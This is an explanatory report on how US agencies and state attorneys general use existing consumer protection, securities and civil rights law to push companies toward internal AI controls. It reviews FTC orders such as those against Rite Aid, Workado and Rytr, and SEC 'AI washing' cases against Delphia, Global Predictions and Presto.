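# Enforcement Actions and Corporate AI Controls in the United States

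## The agencies, their legal powers and what counts as an AI control

Congress has passed no general AI statute, so federal agencies and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) police AI mostly under existing consumer protection, securities and civil rights laws. They bring cases against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, use it in ways that discriminate, or sell AI products that injure users. Most of these cases end in settlements, which often require the company to carry out tests, keep records or accept restrictions.

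Some lawyers and scholars hold that such cases do more than AI statutes or voluntary principles to make companies build internal controls on AI. They argue that general AI statutes are few and mostly too new to have been enforced, and that companies face little consequence for breaking voluntary principles. On this view, older laws are more effective because they are in force and already cover much of what a company does with AI. A careless company charged under one of them faces legal fees, years of oversight and bad publicity, and other companies adopt the settlement's terms to avoid being investigated themselves. If this is right, controls should appear at charged firms soon after the charge, spread to firms in the same line of business, resemble what the orders require, and remain limited where nobody brings cases.

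The idea that uncharged firms can learn from settlements comes from privacy law. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) examined the privacy settlements of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, and concluded that they had shaped American privacy practice more than nearly any statute. Hardly any of the cases had reached a judge, but privacy lawyers studied each settlement to learn what the agency would tolerate, and the head of one large firm's privacy practice read every order as soon as the FTC issued it. This is decent evidence that lawyers read the orders, but it doesn't show what their clients then did. Critics also doubted that there was much to learn from the settlements. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, questioned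 whether fifty-odd separate settlements with particular companies amount to a common law.

The AI version of the claim is now common among practitioners. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026), a law firm's guide to state enforcement, reports that attorneys general have publicly called enforcement actions and substantial settlements the most effective way to regulate AI at this early stage. Both groups have a stake in that view, since the officials are defending their own cases and law firms sell compliance advice. Clearwater's *No new acronyms required* argues that the "laws with teeth" are the privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws already in daily use. But a bank may test its credit model because federal law forbids discrimination in lending, even if no agency has ever charged a bank over such a model. Evidence that existing laws matter therefore doesn't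 show that enforcement actions do.

Several pressures besides enforcement could produce the same controls. States have enacted more than 240 bills that refer to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *In-House Counsel Must Rethink AI Playbook Before Regulators Do*. Bank supervisors examine models year after year without accusing the bank of anything. Private plaintiffs sue over hiring tools, pricing software and harm to children. Large customers can write testing requirements into their contracts, and insurers can refuse cover. Companies also have their own reasons not to ship a system that fails in public. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate, partly because one sets off another. For example, private class actions often follow an attorney general's investigation, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In*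 (2026).

### The authorities and their laws

The FTC has the widest remit, though it largely excludes banks. Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025) sets out a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Unfairness is the broader tool for AI, because a product can be unfair even if its maker never said anything false about it. The current Commission uses it sparingly. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the agency has pulled back from treating AI tools as unlawful on the grounds that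 someone might misuse them, and concentrates on false claims about what AI products do.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the antifraud provisions of the securities laws forbid material misstatements to them. A listed company that falsely claims to have AI can therefore face charges for AI washing, the practice of making false or exaggerated claims about AI. Investment advisers, who manage or advise on other people's money, must also follow the Marketing Rule, which the SEC published in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021). *DOE Shares Results of Marketing Rule Exams* (London, 2024) reproduces the rule's text, which bars untrue statements of material fact in advertisements. The rule also bars any material statement of fact that the adviser has no reasonable basis for believing it could substantiate on demand, so an adviser can break it with a claim that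 nobody has shown to be false.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers lending and other consumer finance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating and requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is difficult when nobody can explain the lender's model. A 2010 statute also bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Because the Bureau supervises the largest banks as well as bringing cases, a bank that improves its credit model may be responding to its examiners rather than to an enforcement case.

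The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal laws against workplace discrimination, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the statutes on age and disability. These laws apply to an employer's hiring decisions whether a manager or software makes them.

State attorneys general rely on state consumer protection acts, which resemble Section 5 and are in some ways stronger. Morgan Lewis notes that these acts often allow a penalty for each violation and require no proof that any individual lost money, and that defendants often struggle to move the cases to federal court. Attorneys general can also use state civil rights, privacy and antitrust law. In February 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, issued a memorandum on how all four kinds of law apply to AI. Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026) treats the memorandum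 as a guide to future complaints, in which a biased hiring tool would lead to a discrimination case and an oversold chatbot to a deception case, and the technology would hardly matter in either. The law firm Benesch, in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), judges that the states have overtaken the federal agencies as the main enforcers on AI.

### How a case proceeds

An FTC consumer protection case is the best kind to follow, because Solove and Hartzog built their argument on such cases. It usually begins when staff get a lead from consumer complaints, the press or the company itself. The agency does not normally disclose that it is investigating.

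If FTC staff need more than a company will volunteer, the agency sends a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers to questions. The recipient may ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand, and if the recipient refuses to comply, the Commission can ask a federal court to enforce it. Complying is a burden, even though a demand is not an allegation of wrongdoing. The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, on October 14, 2026. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. To answer such a demand, a company must find out what controls it has, and this alone may prompt it to add some.

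If the Federal Trade Commission has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, it can issue a complaint. The company can fight before an administrative judge, or in federal court if the Commission sues there, but companies rarely do. Of the 154 privacy complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, only six had no accompanying settlement. They write that companies settle because litigation is expensive, they can do so without admitting anything, and most companies that settled a privacy case paid nothing.

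The settlement takes the form of a consent order. The Commission normally publishes it for thirty days of public comment and then decides whether to make it final, as the FTC (2026) did in August with Cox Media Group and two smaller firms over an "active listening" advertising service. A final order binds the company and commonly requires record-keeping and compliance reports. Some orders also require an independent professional to assess the company's safeguards periodically. In 86 of the 154 privacy cases, some of the terms lasted twenty years. The FTC states that it monitors all its orders.

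A company faces a greater financial risk if it violates a final FTC order, because it then owes a civil penalty for each violation. A federal court sets the amount and can also impose further restrictions. The maximum was $16,000 per violation when Solove and Hartzog wrote, and the FTC adjusts it for inflation. The FTC can also set aside an order, as it did in December 2025 for Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, on the ground that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5.

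An FTC consent order works legally as a contract between the agency and the company that signed it, so it does not bind other companies. The FTC Act lets the Commission seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in conduct it has already condemned, but only if it condemned that conduct in a litigated proceeding, and these cases almost never get that far. Any effect a consent order has on uncharged firms comes from their lawyers treating it as a forecast of future enforcement.

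The other authorities follow broadly similar steps. According to the SEC's *How Investigations Work*, staff start with informal inquiries and can compel testimony once they have a formal order of investigation. They may then send a "Wells notice", which tells the target what charges they intend to recommend and invites a reply. Only the Commission can authorise a case, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The EEOC usually starts from a worker's complaint and must attempt conciliation before it sues. State attorneys general often investigate jointly, and a single settlement can then cover dozens of states.

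### Five types of AI control

An AI control is a standing internal practice that limits what a firm's AI does or what the firm says about it. Fines, one-off refunds and written policies that nobody follows are not controls. The controls that companies adopt, and that orders require, fall into five types.

| Type of control | What the firm routinely does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | Holds evidence for a statement about its AI before publishing it | An engineer must approve the accuracy figure in an advertisement |
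| Testing before release | Tries the system for errors, bias or dangerous behaviour, and delays the launch if the results are bad | A lender compares a model's approval rates across racial groups |
| Naming responsible people | Gives particular staff the duty and the power to approve or stop a use of AI | A committee of lawyers and engineers signs off on each new hiring tool |
| Monitoring and incident response | Records what the system does in use and has a plan for when it goes wrong | A company logs an AI agent's actions and can shut it off |
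| Limits on the product | Blocks certain users, uses or functions | A companion chatbot refuses accounts to children |

All five appear in law firms' advice. Morgan Lewis recommends governance committees and bias audits, and Troutman Pepper Locke wants companies to substantiate performance claims before making them. Some advice goes further than any case has. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson remarked at a public event in September 2026 that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, concluded that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised an AI agent's task and what limits applied. That may be good advice, but Ferguson's remark does not have the force of an order.

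The legal ground of a case affects which controls it can plausibly produce. A company that has deceived its customers can usually comply by correcting the advertisement and checking the next one, without changing the product. Unfairness and discrimination cases concern what the system does to people, so they push companies toward testing, monitoring and product limits. An agency that brings mainly deception cases will therefore probably improve companies' marketing more than their engineering.

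### Four grades of evidence

The text of an order is the weakest evidence that a case changed a company's controls. It establishes the company's duty, and the penalties for breach give the company a reason to comply, but the text doesn't show whether the company complied. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy?*, published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff, asks whether the FTC's orders have become a "paper tiger" even though they come with two decades of oversight and regular outside assessments.

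A company's own report that it has made the change is somewhat better evidence, because it describes something already done and a false report to a regulator is risky. But the company chooses what to describe and has an incentive to describe it favorably. Outside observation avoids this problem. Researchers can test a product before and after a case, and a court-appointed monitor can examine internal records that researchers never see.

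Evidence that uncharged firms have adopted the same control ranks highest, because the claim is about companies in general and most companies will never face a case. No order compels these firms, so if cases led them to adopt the control, enforcement reaches far beyond its targets. The ranking is based on how much of the claim the evidence could support. Adoption still has to be observed, since a firm's announcement is not enough. This evidence is also the most open to other explanations, because every other pressure to adopt the control acts on uncharged firms too.

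Causation is hard to establish at all four grades. A scandal can prompt both the investigation and the repair, so the company might have fixed its product without the government. Agencies also tend to pick firms with unusually bad practices, and some of those firms would have improved anyway. Industry can also influence the agency. Solove and Hartzog found that the FTC wrote existing norms and best practices into its privacy standards, so an order may resemble industry practice only because the agency copied it. Comparison with similar firms that faced no case helps with most of these problems, as does careful attention to dates. But dates can mislead because investigations are normally confidential. A company may add a control in response to a demand that no outsider knows about, and the change will look voluntary.

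## What Federal Trade Commission orders on AI require firms to do

Most of the FTC's orders on AI regulate advertising. A company that exaggerated what its AI could do must have evidence for such claims in future, but it can keep selling the product. People who sold get-rich schemes marketed as AI usually have to leave that business. Few orders govern how a company tests or runs an AI system, and the most extensive of these is the 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

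The table lists the main settlements other than the business-opportunity cases, with the year in which the FTC announced each one.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Payment | Type of control required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid (2023) | Face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | None | Testing, responsible staff, monitoring, product limits |
| Rytr (2024, set aside 2025) | Its AI tool mass-produced fake reviews | None | Product limit: no review-writing service |
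| DoNotPay (2024) | Its "robot lawyer" had no proven legal ability | $193,000 | Checking claims |
| Evolv (2024) | Its AI scanners missed weapons they supposedly always caught | None | Checking claims |
| IntelliVision (2024) | It had no proof that its face recognition was free of bias | None | Checking claims |
| Workado (2025) | It advertised 98% accuracy for a detector that scored 53% | None | Checking claims, with detailed test records |
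| Cox Media Group, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works (2026) | They invented an AI service that listened to conversations | $930,000 in total | Checking claims |

### Evidence for advertising claims

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. The agency said this was because the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, although Workado claimed to have developed it on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

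The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. That means tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must keep the test protocol and the reasons for its methods, the test data and its sources, and any statistical analysis, including tables of which texts the tool classified correctly. It must also record how it kept training examples out of the test set and why the test data suited the product's expected uses. Writing that last explanation would probably have revealed a detector that worked on academic papers but failed on blog posts.

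These are good standards for testing any classifier, but Workado has to meet them only if it advertises accuracy. It could sell an untested detector and still comply, as long as it made no claims about how well the detector works. Workado also had to email its customers about the settlement, and for four years it must report annually, under penalty of perjury, on what it has changed to comply. The order lasts twenty years.

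Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered security scanners and had them in more than 800 schools. The company advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

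The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about weapons detection, false alarms, test results and the use of AI, among other things. It does not require Evolv to make its scanners better at detecting knives. Its most unusual term gave some schools 60 days to cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners or made a repeat purchase did not qualify, presumably because they had already been able to evaluate the scanners.

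Two commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could demand that cancellation right. In 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled that the part of the FTC Act used in the Evolv case lets the agency obtain injunctions but not money. Ferguson, not yet the chair, called the question close but thought the cancellation right had the characteristics of an injunction. Holyoak disagreed because it rewrote existing contracts and suspended payments. The ruling helps to explain why five of the seven settlements in the table involved no payment. The FTC can still recover money if a company breaks a specific rule or an existing order, or agrees to pay, but a first offender in an ordinary deception case often has to do little more than stop making the claim.

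IntelliVision, a supplier of face recognition software, advertised "zero" gender and racial bias and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reported that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. IntelliVision must now have reliable test results before it claims accuracy, freedom from bias or the ability to detect someone holding up a photograph. As in Workado's case, the duty applies only if the company makes the claim, so IntelliVision could comply by dropping its statements about bias, even if the software misidentified some groups more often than others.

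DoNotPay called its subscription chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the chatbot performed at a lawyer's level or hired attorneys to check its legal features. According to the FTC's letters to people who commented on the case, DoNotPay also claimed it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address. The order required the company to pay and to notify consumers, and it prohibits the company from advertising that a service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

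The Cox Media Group case came later and involved more money. Cox and two small marketing firms sold local businesses a service that supposedly picked up conversations through consumers' smart devices and used them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the firms lied about the service and falsely claimed that consumers had opted in to it. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports the agency's position that the firms would have broken the law even if the service had worked. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the Commission finalized the orders on August 26, 2026, by a 2–0 vote, with three of its five seats vacant.

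These orders show that a company needs evidence for its claims about its AI, but they are less clear about how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring judged in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards were still developing and would probably cover how a company trained its model as well as how it tested it. Workado's list of test records is therefore one of the more useful guides available.

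### Bans in business-opportunity cases

Many of the FTC's AI cases concern an old kind of fraud. In September 2024 the agency announced five cases as "Operation AI Comply". According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff described three of them as familiar business-opportunity schemes, in which a seller promises buyers an income from a ready-made business.

Air AI, Click Profit and Growth Cave belong to the same group. Air AI told small businesses that its software could do the work of human sales staff, and the FTC alleged that it failed to honor its refund guarantees. Click Profit sold online stores that were supposed to use AI to earn passive income. Growth Cave also marketed an online business as a source of income. The cases ended in bans on selling business opportunities. In such cases, the FTC often obtains a judgment for the full amount that customers lost, then suspends most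 of it because the defendants cannot pay.

A ban protects future buyers, but a software company can learn little from it about testing or monitoring. In these cases, AI was mainly part of the sales pitch, and the defendants have to leave the business rather than run it better. A count of the FTC's AI cases would therefore better measure the pressure on ordinary companies if it left most of these out.

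### Rite Aid's required controls

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. When the system matched a customer to a photo on the watchlist, it alerted staff, who might follow the customer, search them or tell them to leave. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in stores in Black and Asian communities. In one incident, staff searched an 11-year-old girl.

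The FTC filed a lawsuit against Rite Aid, together with a settlement, on December 19, 2023. According to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), the agency alleged that Rite Aid's use of face recognition was unfair and that the company had violated a 2010 order on data security. The unfairness charge did not depend on any false advertising. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* attributes the charge to Rite Aid's failure to enforce the image quality that the technology needed, train its employees properly, or examine whether the system would harm people more because of their race or gender.

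The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. The company also had to delete the photos and videos it had used in the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. According to HIPAA Journal, it had 45 days to delete its own copies and 60 days to identify the third parties that had received images and tell them to delete theirs.

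The testing terms apply if Rite Aid wants to use face recognition after the ban ends, or another automated system that identifies or tracks people by their bodies or voices. It must first set up a written program, run by a qualified employee, to find and reduce the risk that the system will injure people, cost them money or damage their reputation. Before using the system, and at least once a year afterwards, Rite Aid must assess how often it gives wrong results under conditions like those in its stores, because a laboratory error rate would be a poor guide to its accuracy on blurred footage from a ceiling camera.

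The same assessment must examine whether errors fall more heavily on people of a particular race, ethnicity, sex, age or disability. An acceptable average error rate can hide a high rate for a smaller group. Rite Aid must also consider how the system is used, including which stores have it. Installing it mainly in certain neighborhoods would expose their residents to more false alerts, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

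Once the system is running, Rite Aid must also control the quality of the images it uses and train the staff who act on alerts. It must notify people when it adds them to a watchlist and when it takes action against them because of a match. According to the FTC, the company also has to investigate complaints and answer them in writing, post clear notices in its stores and delete biometric information within five years. Complaints help the company monitor the system as well as treat customers fairly, because a wrongly identified customer is often the only person who knows about the error.

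Rite Aid must stop using the system if it cannot control the risks to consumers. If the order required only testing, the company could record bad results and keep using the system. The chief executive must certify every year that the company is complying, and independent assessors must review its data security.

None of the AI-washing orders has terms comparable to those in the Rite Aid order, because those cases rested on deception and Rite Aid's rested on unfairness. But Rite Aid could avoid the most detailed duties by never using biometric surveillance again, so the order is more useful as a model for other companies than as proof that anyone built these controls. Mayer Brown presented it to clients as an indication of what could happen to businesses that ignored the FTC's guidance on biometric technology.

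### Deletion of models

The FTC began ordering companies to delete models because companies that deleted only the data kept most of the benefit. A model trained on photographs keeps working after the photographs are gone, so a company could collect data unlawfully, train on it, hand over or erase the data when caught, and continue to sell the product.

Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever, settled with the FTC in 2021. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept photos from deactivated accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made from users' pictures, and the face recognition models and algorithms it had spent years developing with users' photos or videos. The settlement did not require the company to pay any money.

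Later orders applied the remedy to other kinds of data. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app collected from children without their parents' permission, and it paid $1.5 million. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had to delete models and other products derived from customer videos that its staff reviewed unlawfully. The Rite Aid order followed later that year.

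Deletion is a single act rather than an AI control, but it gives other companies a reason to adopt one, which is to record where their training data came from and what permission they had to use it. Without that record, a company facing the FTC may be unable to show which of its models are free of the disputed data. The threat is harder to judge for general-purpose models, which developers train on data from a very large number of sources. Destroying one over a single bad dataset would cause a far greater loss than Everalbum's, and a court or commission might hesitate to order it.

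### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 functions for producing emails, blog posts and other text. From April 2021, one function wrote testimonials and reviews based on a few words and a tone chosen by the user. In one example in the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner, describing a shinier coat and less shedding, neither of which the user had mentioned.

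Some subscribers used the function to generate more reviews than any honest customer would need. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month, and another produced more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a doctrine that holds a company responsible for giving others the tools to deceive. It also called the service unfair, arguing that large numbers of fake reviews would harm shoppers and honest competitors while offering no real benefit. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes the settlement, which banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose but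 required no payment. The Commission approved the final order that December by a vote of 3–2.

Rytr had already removed the review function when the FTC announced the case, as Holyoak noted in her dissent. The order therefore did not cause the removal, though the investigation may have.

Ferguson and Holyoak both dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority would make the seller of any useful tool, from pencils to smartphones, liable because a customer might misuse it. Holyoak thought a draft could help an honest reviewer remember details worth mentioning. She also objected to pursuing a doubtful legal theory through a settlement, because other companies pay attention to settlements and may change what they do for fear of enforcement. Supporters of enforcement also expect uncharged firms to change their behavior, but Holyoak considered this a danger when no court had tested the theory.

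In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration, and to review all its own orders and change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only sitting commissioners, voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under the plan.

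The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* identifies three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception: it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product to break the law. The Commission found that the 2024 complaint against Rytr fit none of them, because it did not allege that anyone had published a review written with Rytr or that Rytr knew of any unlawful use. In the Commission's view, the unfairness charge failed too, because the complaint showed no likely injury and gave no evidence that the harm outweighed the benefits. The Commission concluded that, without a violation, the order protected nobody and burdened a young industry.

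Consumer groups had defended the original case. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users could get a review of a product without entering anything about their experience with it. Consumer Reports (2024) compared Rytr to companies with poor data security. In nearly a hundred cases since 2005, the FTC had required companies to anticipate how attackers might abuse their systems, and it had won a case against Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on accounts they did not control. Consumer Reports argued that a company isn't responsible for every misuse but must take precautions when the burden is smaller than the harm they would prevent. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) condemned the reversal for putting technology companies' profits over people.

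The 2025 Commission was right that the complaint had a serious gap, because investigators had Rytr's usage records but didn't identify a single published fake review. But the Commission also wrote that the complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, creating an editable first draft. The paragraph it cited describes only producing genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, and the complaint elsewhere denies that the service had any significant legitimate use. Generating tens of thousands of reviews of replica handbags in a month also seems a good reason to suspect fraud. A complaint alleging that Rytr saw those numbers and did nothing would have come much closer to meeting the knowledge requirement.

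The ban was also open to criticism. Consumer Reports supported it, but its own argument about reasonable precautions points toward limiting the number of reviews per user and checking the accounts with the heaviest use. Other companies could have copied those AI controls.

The order lasted a year and six days, too short a time for other companies to rely on it as a guide. Its reversal did not weaken the AI-washing cases, since the Commission cited DoNotPay in the reversal as an example of the enforcement it would continue. Fake reviews are still prohibited under a 2024 FTC rule, and Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the agency also wrote to companies about that rule. But developers now have less reason to fear an FTC case over what their customers do with a general-purpose tool, which weakens one reason to monitor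 for misuse.

### The proposed policy on altered AI outputs

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law to the design of AI models. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the FTC's reasoning that people generally use AI systems to get accurate answers, so a company that deliberately steers outputs away from what users reasonably expect may be deceiving them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the statement targets undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones. For example, a vendor might be at risk if it adjusted a hiring model to recommend similar shares of men and women without telling the employers who bought it.

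According to Spencer Fane (2026), a wrong answer caused by technical limits would not violate Section 5 under the statement, and blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks would not raise a problem either. A company could still be liable for overstating its system's accuracy.

The proposal carries out a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as such a law and argued that federal law displaces it wherever the two conflict. A company might then have to choose between breaching a state duty to reduce discrimination and risking a federal accusation of deception. The conflict would be greatest where a company alters results to make outcomes more equal. Reducing false matches for Black customers, as Rite Aid would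 have to do, makes a system more accurate and shouldn't raise the same problem.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). It argued that the First Amendment does not allow a government agency to decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that letting companies escape liability by publishing disclaimers would make the problem worse. It also argued that Section 5 gives the FTC no power to displace state laws that Congress has left in place, and warned that vague wording would let officials informally pressure developers to change their models' outputs.

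The objection about state law is persuasive, because an agency's enforcement policy statement doesn't have the force of a statute or a binding rule. A judge could reject the FTC's reading entirely. According to Arnold & Porter, Colorado has also revised its act since the executive order singled it out, so part of what the order targeted has changed. The statement was still a proposal when the comment period closed on July 31, 2026. Even a final version would be guidance, and its effect on companies would depend on whether they expected the FTC to bring a case under it.

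### The companion chatbot study

The FTC can also require companies to provide information for a general study, even if it does not suspect any of them of breaking the law. On September 11, 2025, it used this power on seven companies that offer chatbots to consumers: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025), the agency wanted to know how the companies evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions, and how they limit use by children and teenagers.

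Such a study imposes no controls, and its report can take years. The agency sent similar demands to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. The questions may still prompt companies to make changes, as a civil investigative demand can. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it mentioned questions from regulators among its reasons. But parents were already suing the company over harm to their children in widely covered cases, so the FTC's study was at most one influence on the decision.

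## Securities and Exchange Commission cases on false claims about AI

Like the FTC's advertising orders, the SEC's AI cases concern what companies say. But investment advisers and listed companies also have a legal duty to keep procedures that catch false statements, so the SEC can charge a company for lacking those procedures as well as for making the statement. It did so against Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto Automation. Two of the three had left the regulated business by the time they settled, and the SEC did not specify what the missing procedures should look like.

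### When a false AI claim breaks securities law

A false claim about AI is a securities matter only if it is material, which means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In its order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the SEC argued for materiality by citing an analyst who covered the company's stock. The analyst hadn't known how heavily Presto's voice product relied on human workers, and would have taken this into account when rating the stock. A stated automation rate can meet the materiality test, but a vague boast about "smart" software would probably fail it.

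The SEC does not always have to prove that a company lied about AI on purpose. The main antifraud rule requires intent or recklessness, but under part of the Securities Act the SEC needs to show only that a company negligently obtained money through a misleading statement. This gives companies a reason to adopt controls, because checking their statements helps them answer a charge of negligence, though it does little to stop a founder who intends to lie.

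The Compliance Rule also requires advisers registered with the SEC to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations. Another rule requires companies with registered securities to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting accurate information into their SEC filings and to the managers who decide what to disclose.

### Delphia and Global Predictions

Delphia, a Toronto company, ran an automated investment service for American clients. From 2019 it claimed that its algorithms learned from data its clients shared, but it never used that data to invest. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) describes how long the company took to stop making the claim. In July 2021, Delphia admitted to SEC examiners that it had used no client data. The next month it corrected the brochure that advisers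 must file with the SEC, and in October it promised to review all its marketing and regulatory documents. It also appointed a compliance manager and hired two outside compliance firms.

Delphia's false claims continued until August 2023 in press releases, client emails and social media posts. The SEC blamed weak procedures. Delphia had some advertising policies but none on social media, and it had never made clear which employees and consultants had to review and approve an advertisement. Hiring compliance staff didn't solve the problem because they had no established process to follow.

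Delphia had already closed its investing business in December 2023, according to *SEC's AI washing charges 'a marketing stunt': Delphia CEO* (Brownell, 2024). The law firm Davis Polk says Delphia's registration as an adviser ended in January 2024, two months before the settlement. The order therefore came too late to improve Delphia's procedures. The chief executive, Andrew Peek, told customers that the SEC's announcement was "more of a marketing stunt". He conceded that some marketing sentences were mistaken but maintained that Delphia had used machine learning to forecast company results.

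Global Predictions offered investment recommendations through an online platform with a chatbot. It called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not produce documents to support the claim. The chatbot passed on recommendations but did not generate them. The firm also advertised a tax service that did not exist and claimed more than $6 billion of assets on its platform while reporting none under management. Before settling, it removed the offending advertisements, hired a consultant to review its marketing and trained its staff.

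### Rimar Capital and Presto

The SEC's *In the Matter of Rimar Capital USA, Inc* (2024) describes a much smaller operation. Its only employee, Itai Liptz, was both investment manager and chief compliance officer. With the help of a board member, Clifford Boro, Liptz raised $3.725 million from 45 investors for Rimar, which supposedly used AI to trade automatically but had no trading application at the time. In its pitch decks, Rimar claimed to manage $16 million to $20 million, but it managed less than $2 million when most of the investors signed up. The inflated figures included the assets of overseas companies that Rimar did not control.

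The SEC charged Boro with negligence for relying on Liptz to ensure the marketing material was accurate. It brought no charge over compliance procedures, presumably because Rimar had registered with individual states and the Compliance Rule covers only SEC-registered advisers.

Presto was the closest of the four to an ordinary listed company, and Gunderson Dettmer's *'AI-Washing'* describes its case as probably the SEC's first AI-washing action against a public company. Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Until September 2022, every unit it deployed commercially ran on another company's technology, which Presto called "our technology" in its filings. Presto then began installing its own version, which turned speech into text but relied on workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, to enter every order.

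Presto nevertheless stated in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported that more than 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, without telling investors that it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. Several executives noticed the problem, and in January 2023 one complained internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its disclosures only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. Between October and December 2023, it named its supplier and revealed that humans entered every order at most of the locations that used its own technology. But the SEC found that as late as December 2024, Presto had no process for reviewing its regular reports and nobody formally responsible for their accuracy. By the time it settled in January 2025, the company had lost its Nasdaq listing and ended its duty to file reports.

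| Firm | What the order demanded | What the firm had already done | Procedures the SEC faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Censure, $225,000 penalty, no further violations | Corrected its brochure, hired compliance staff and consultants, closed the business | No clear approval process for advertising and no social media policy |
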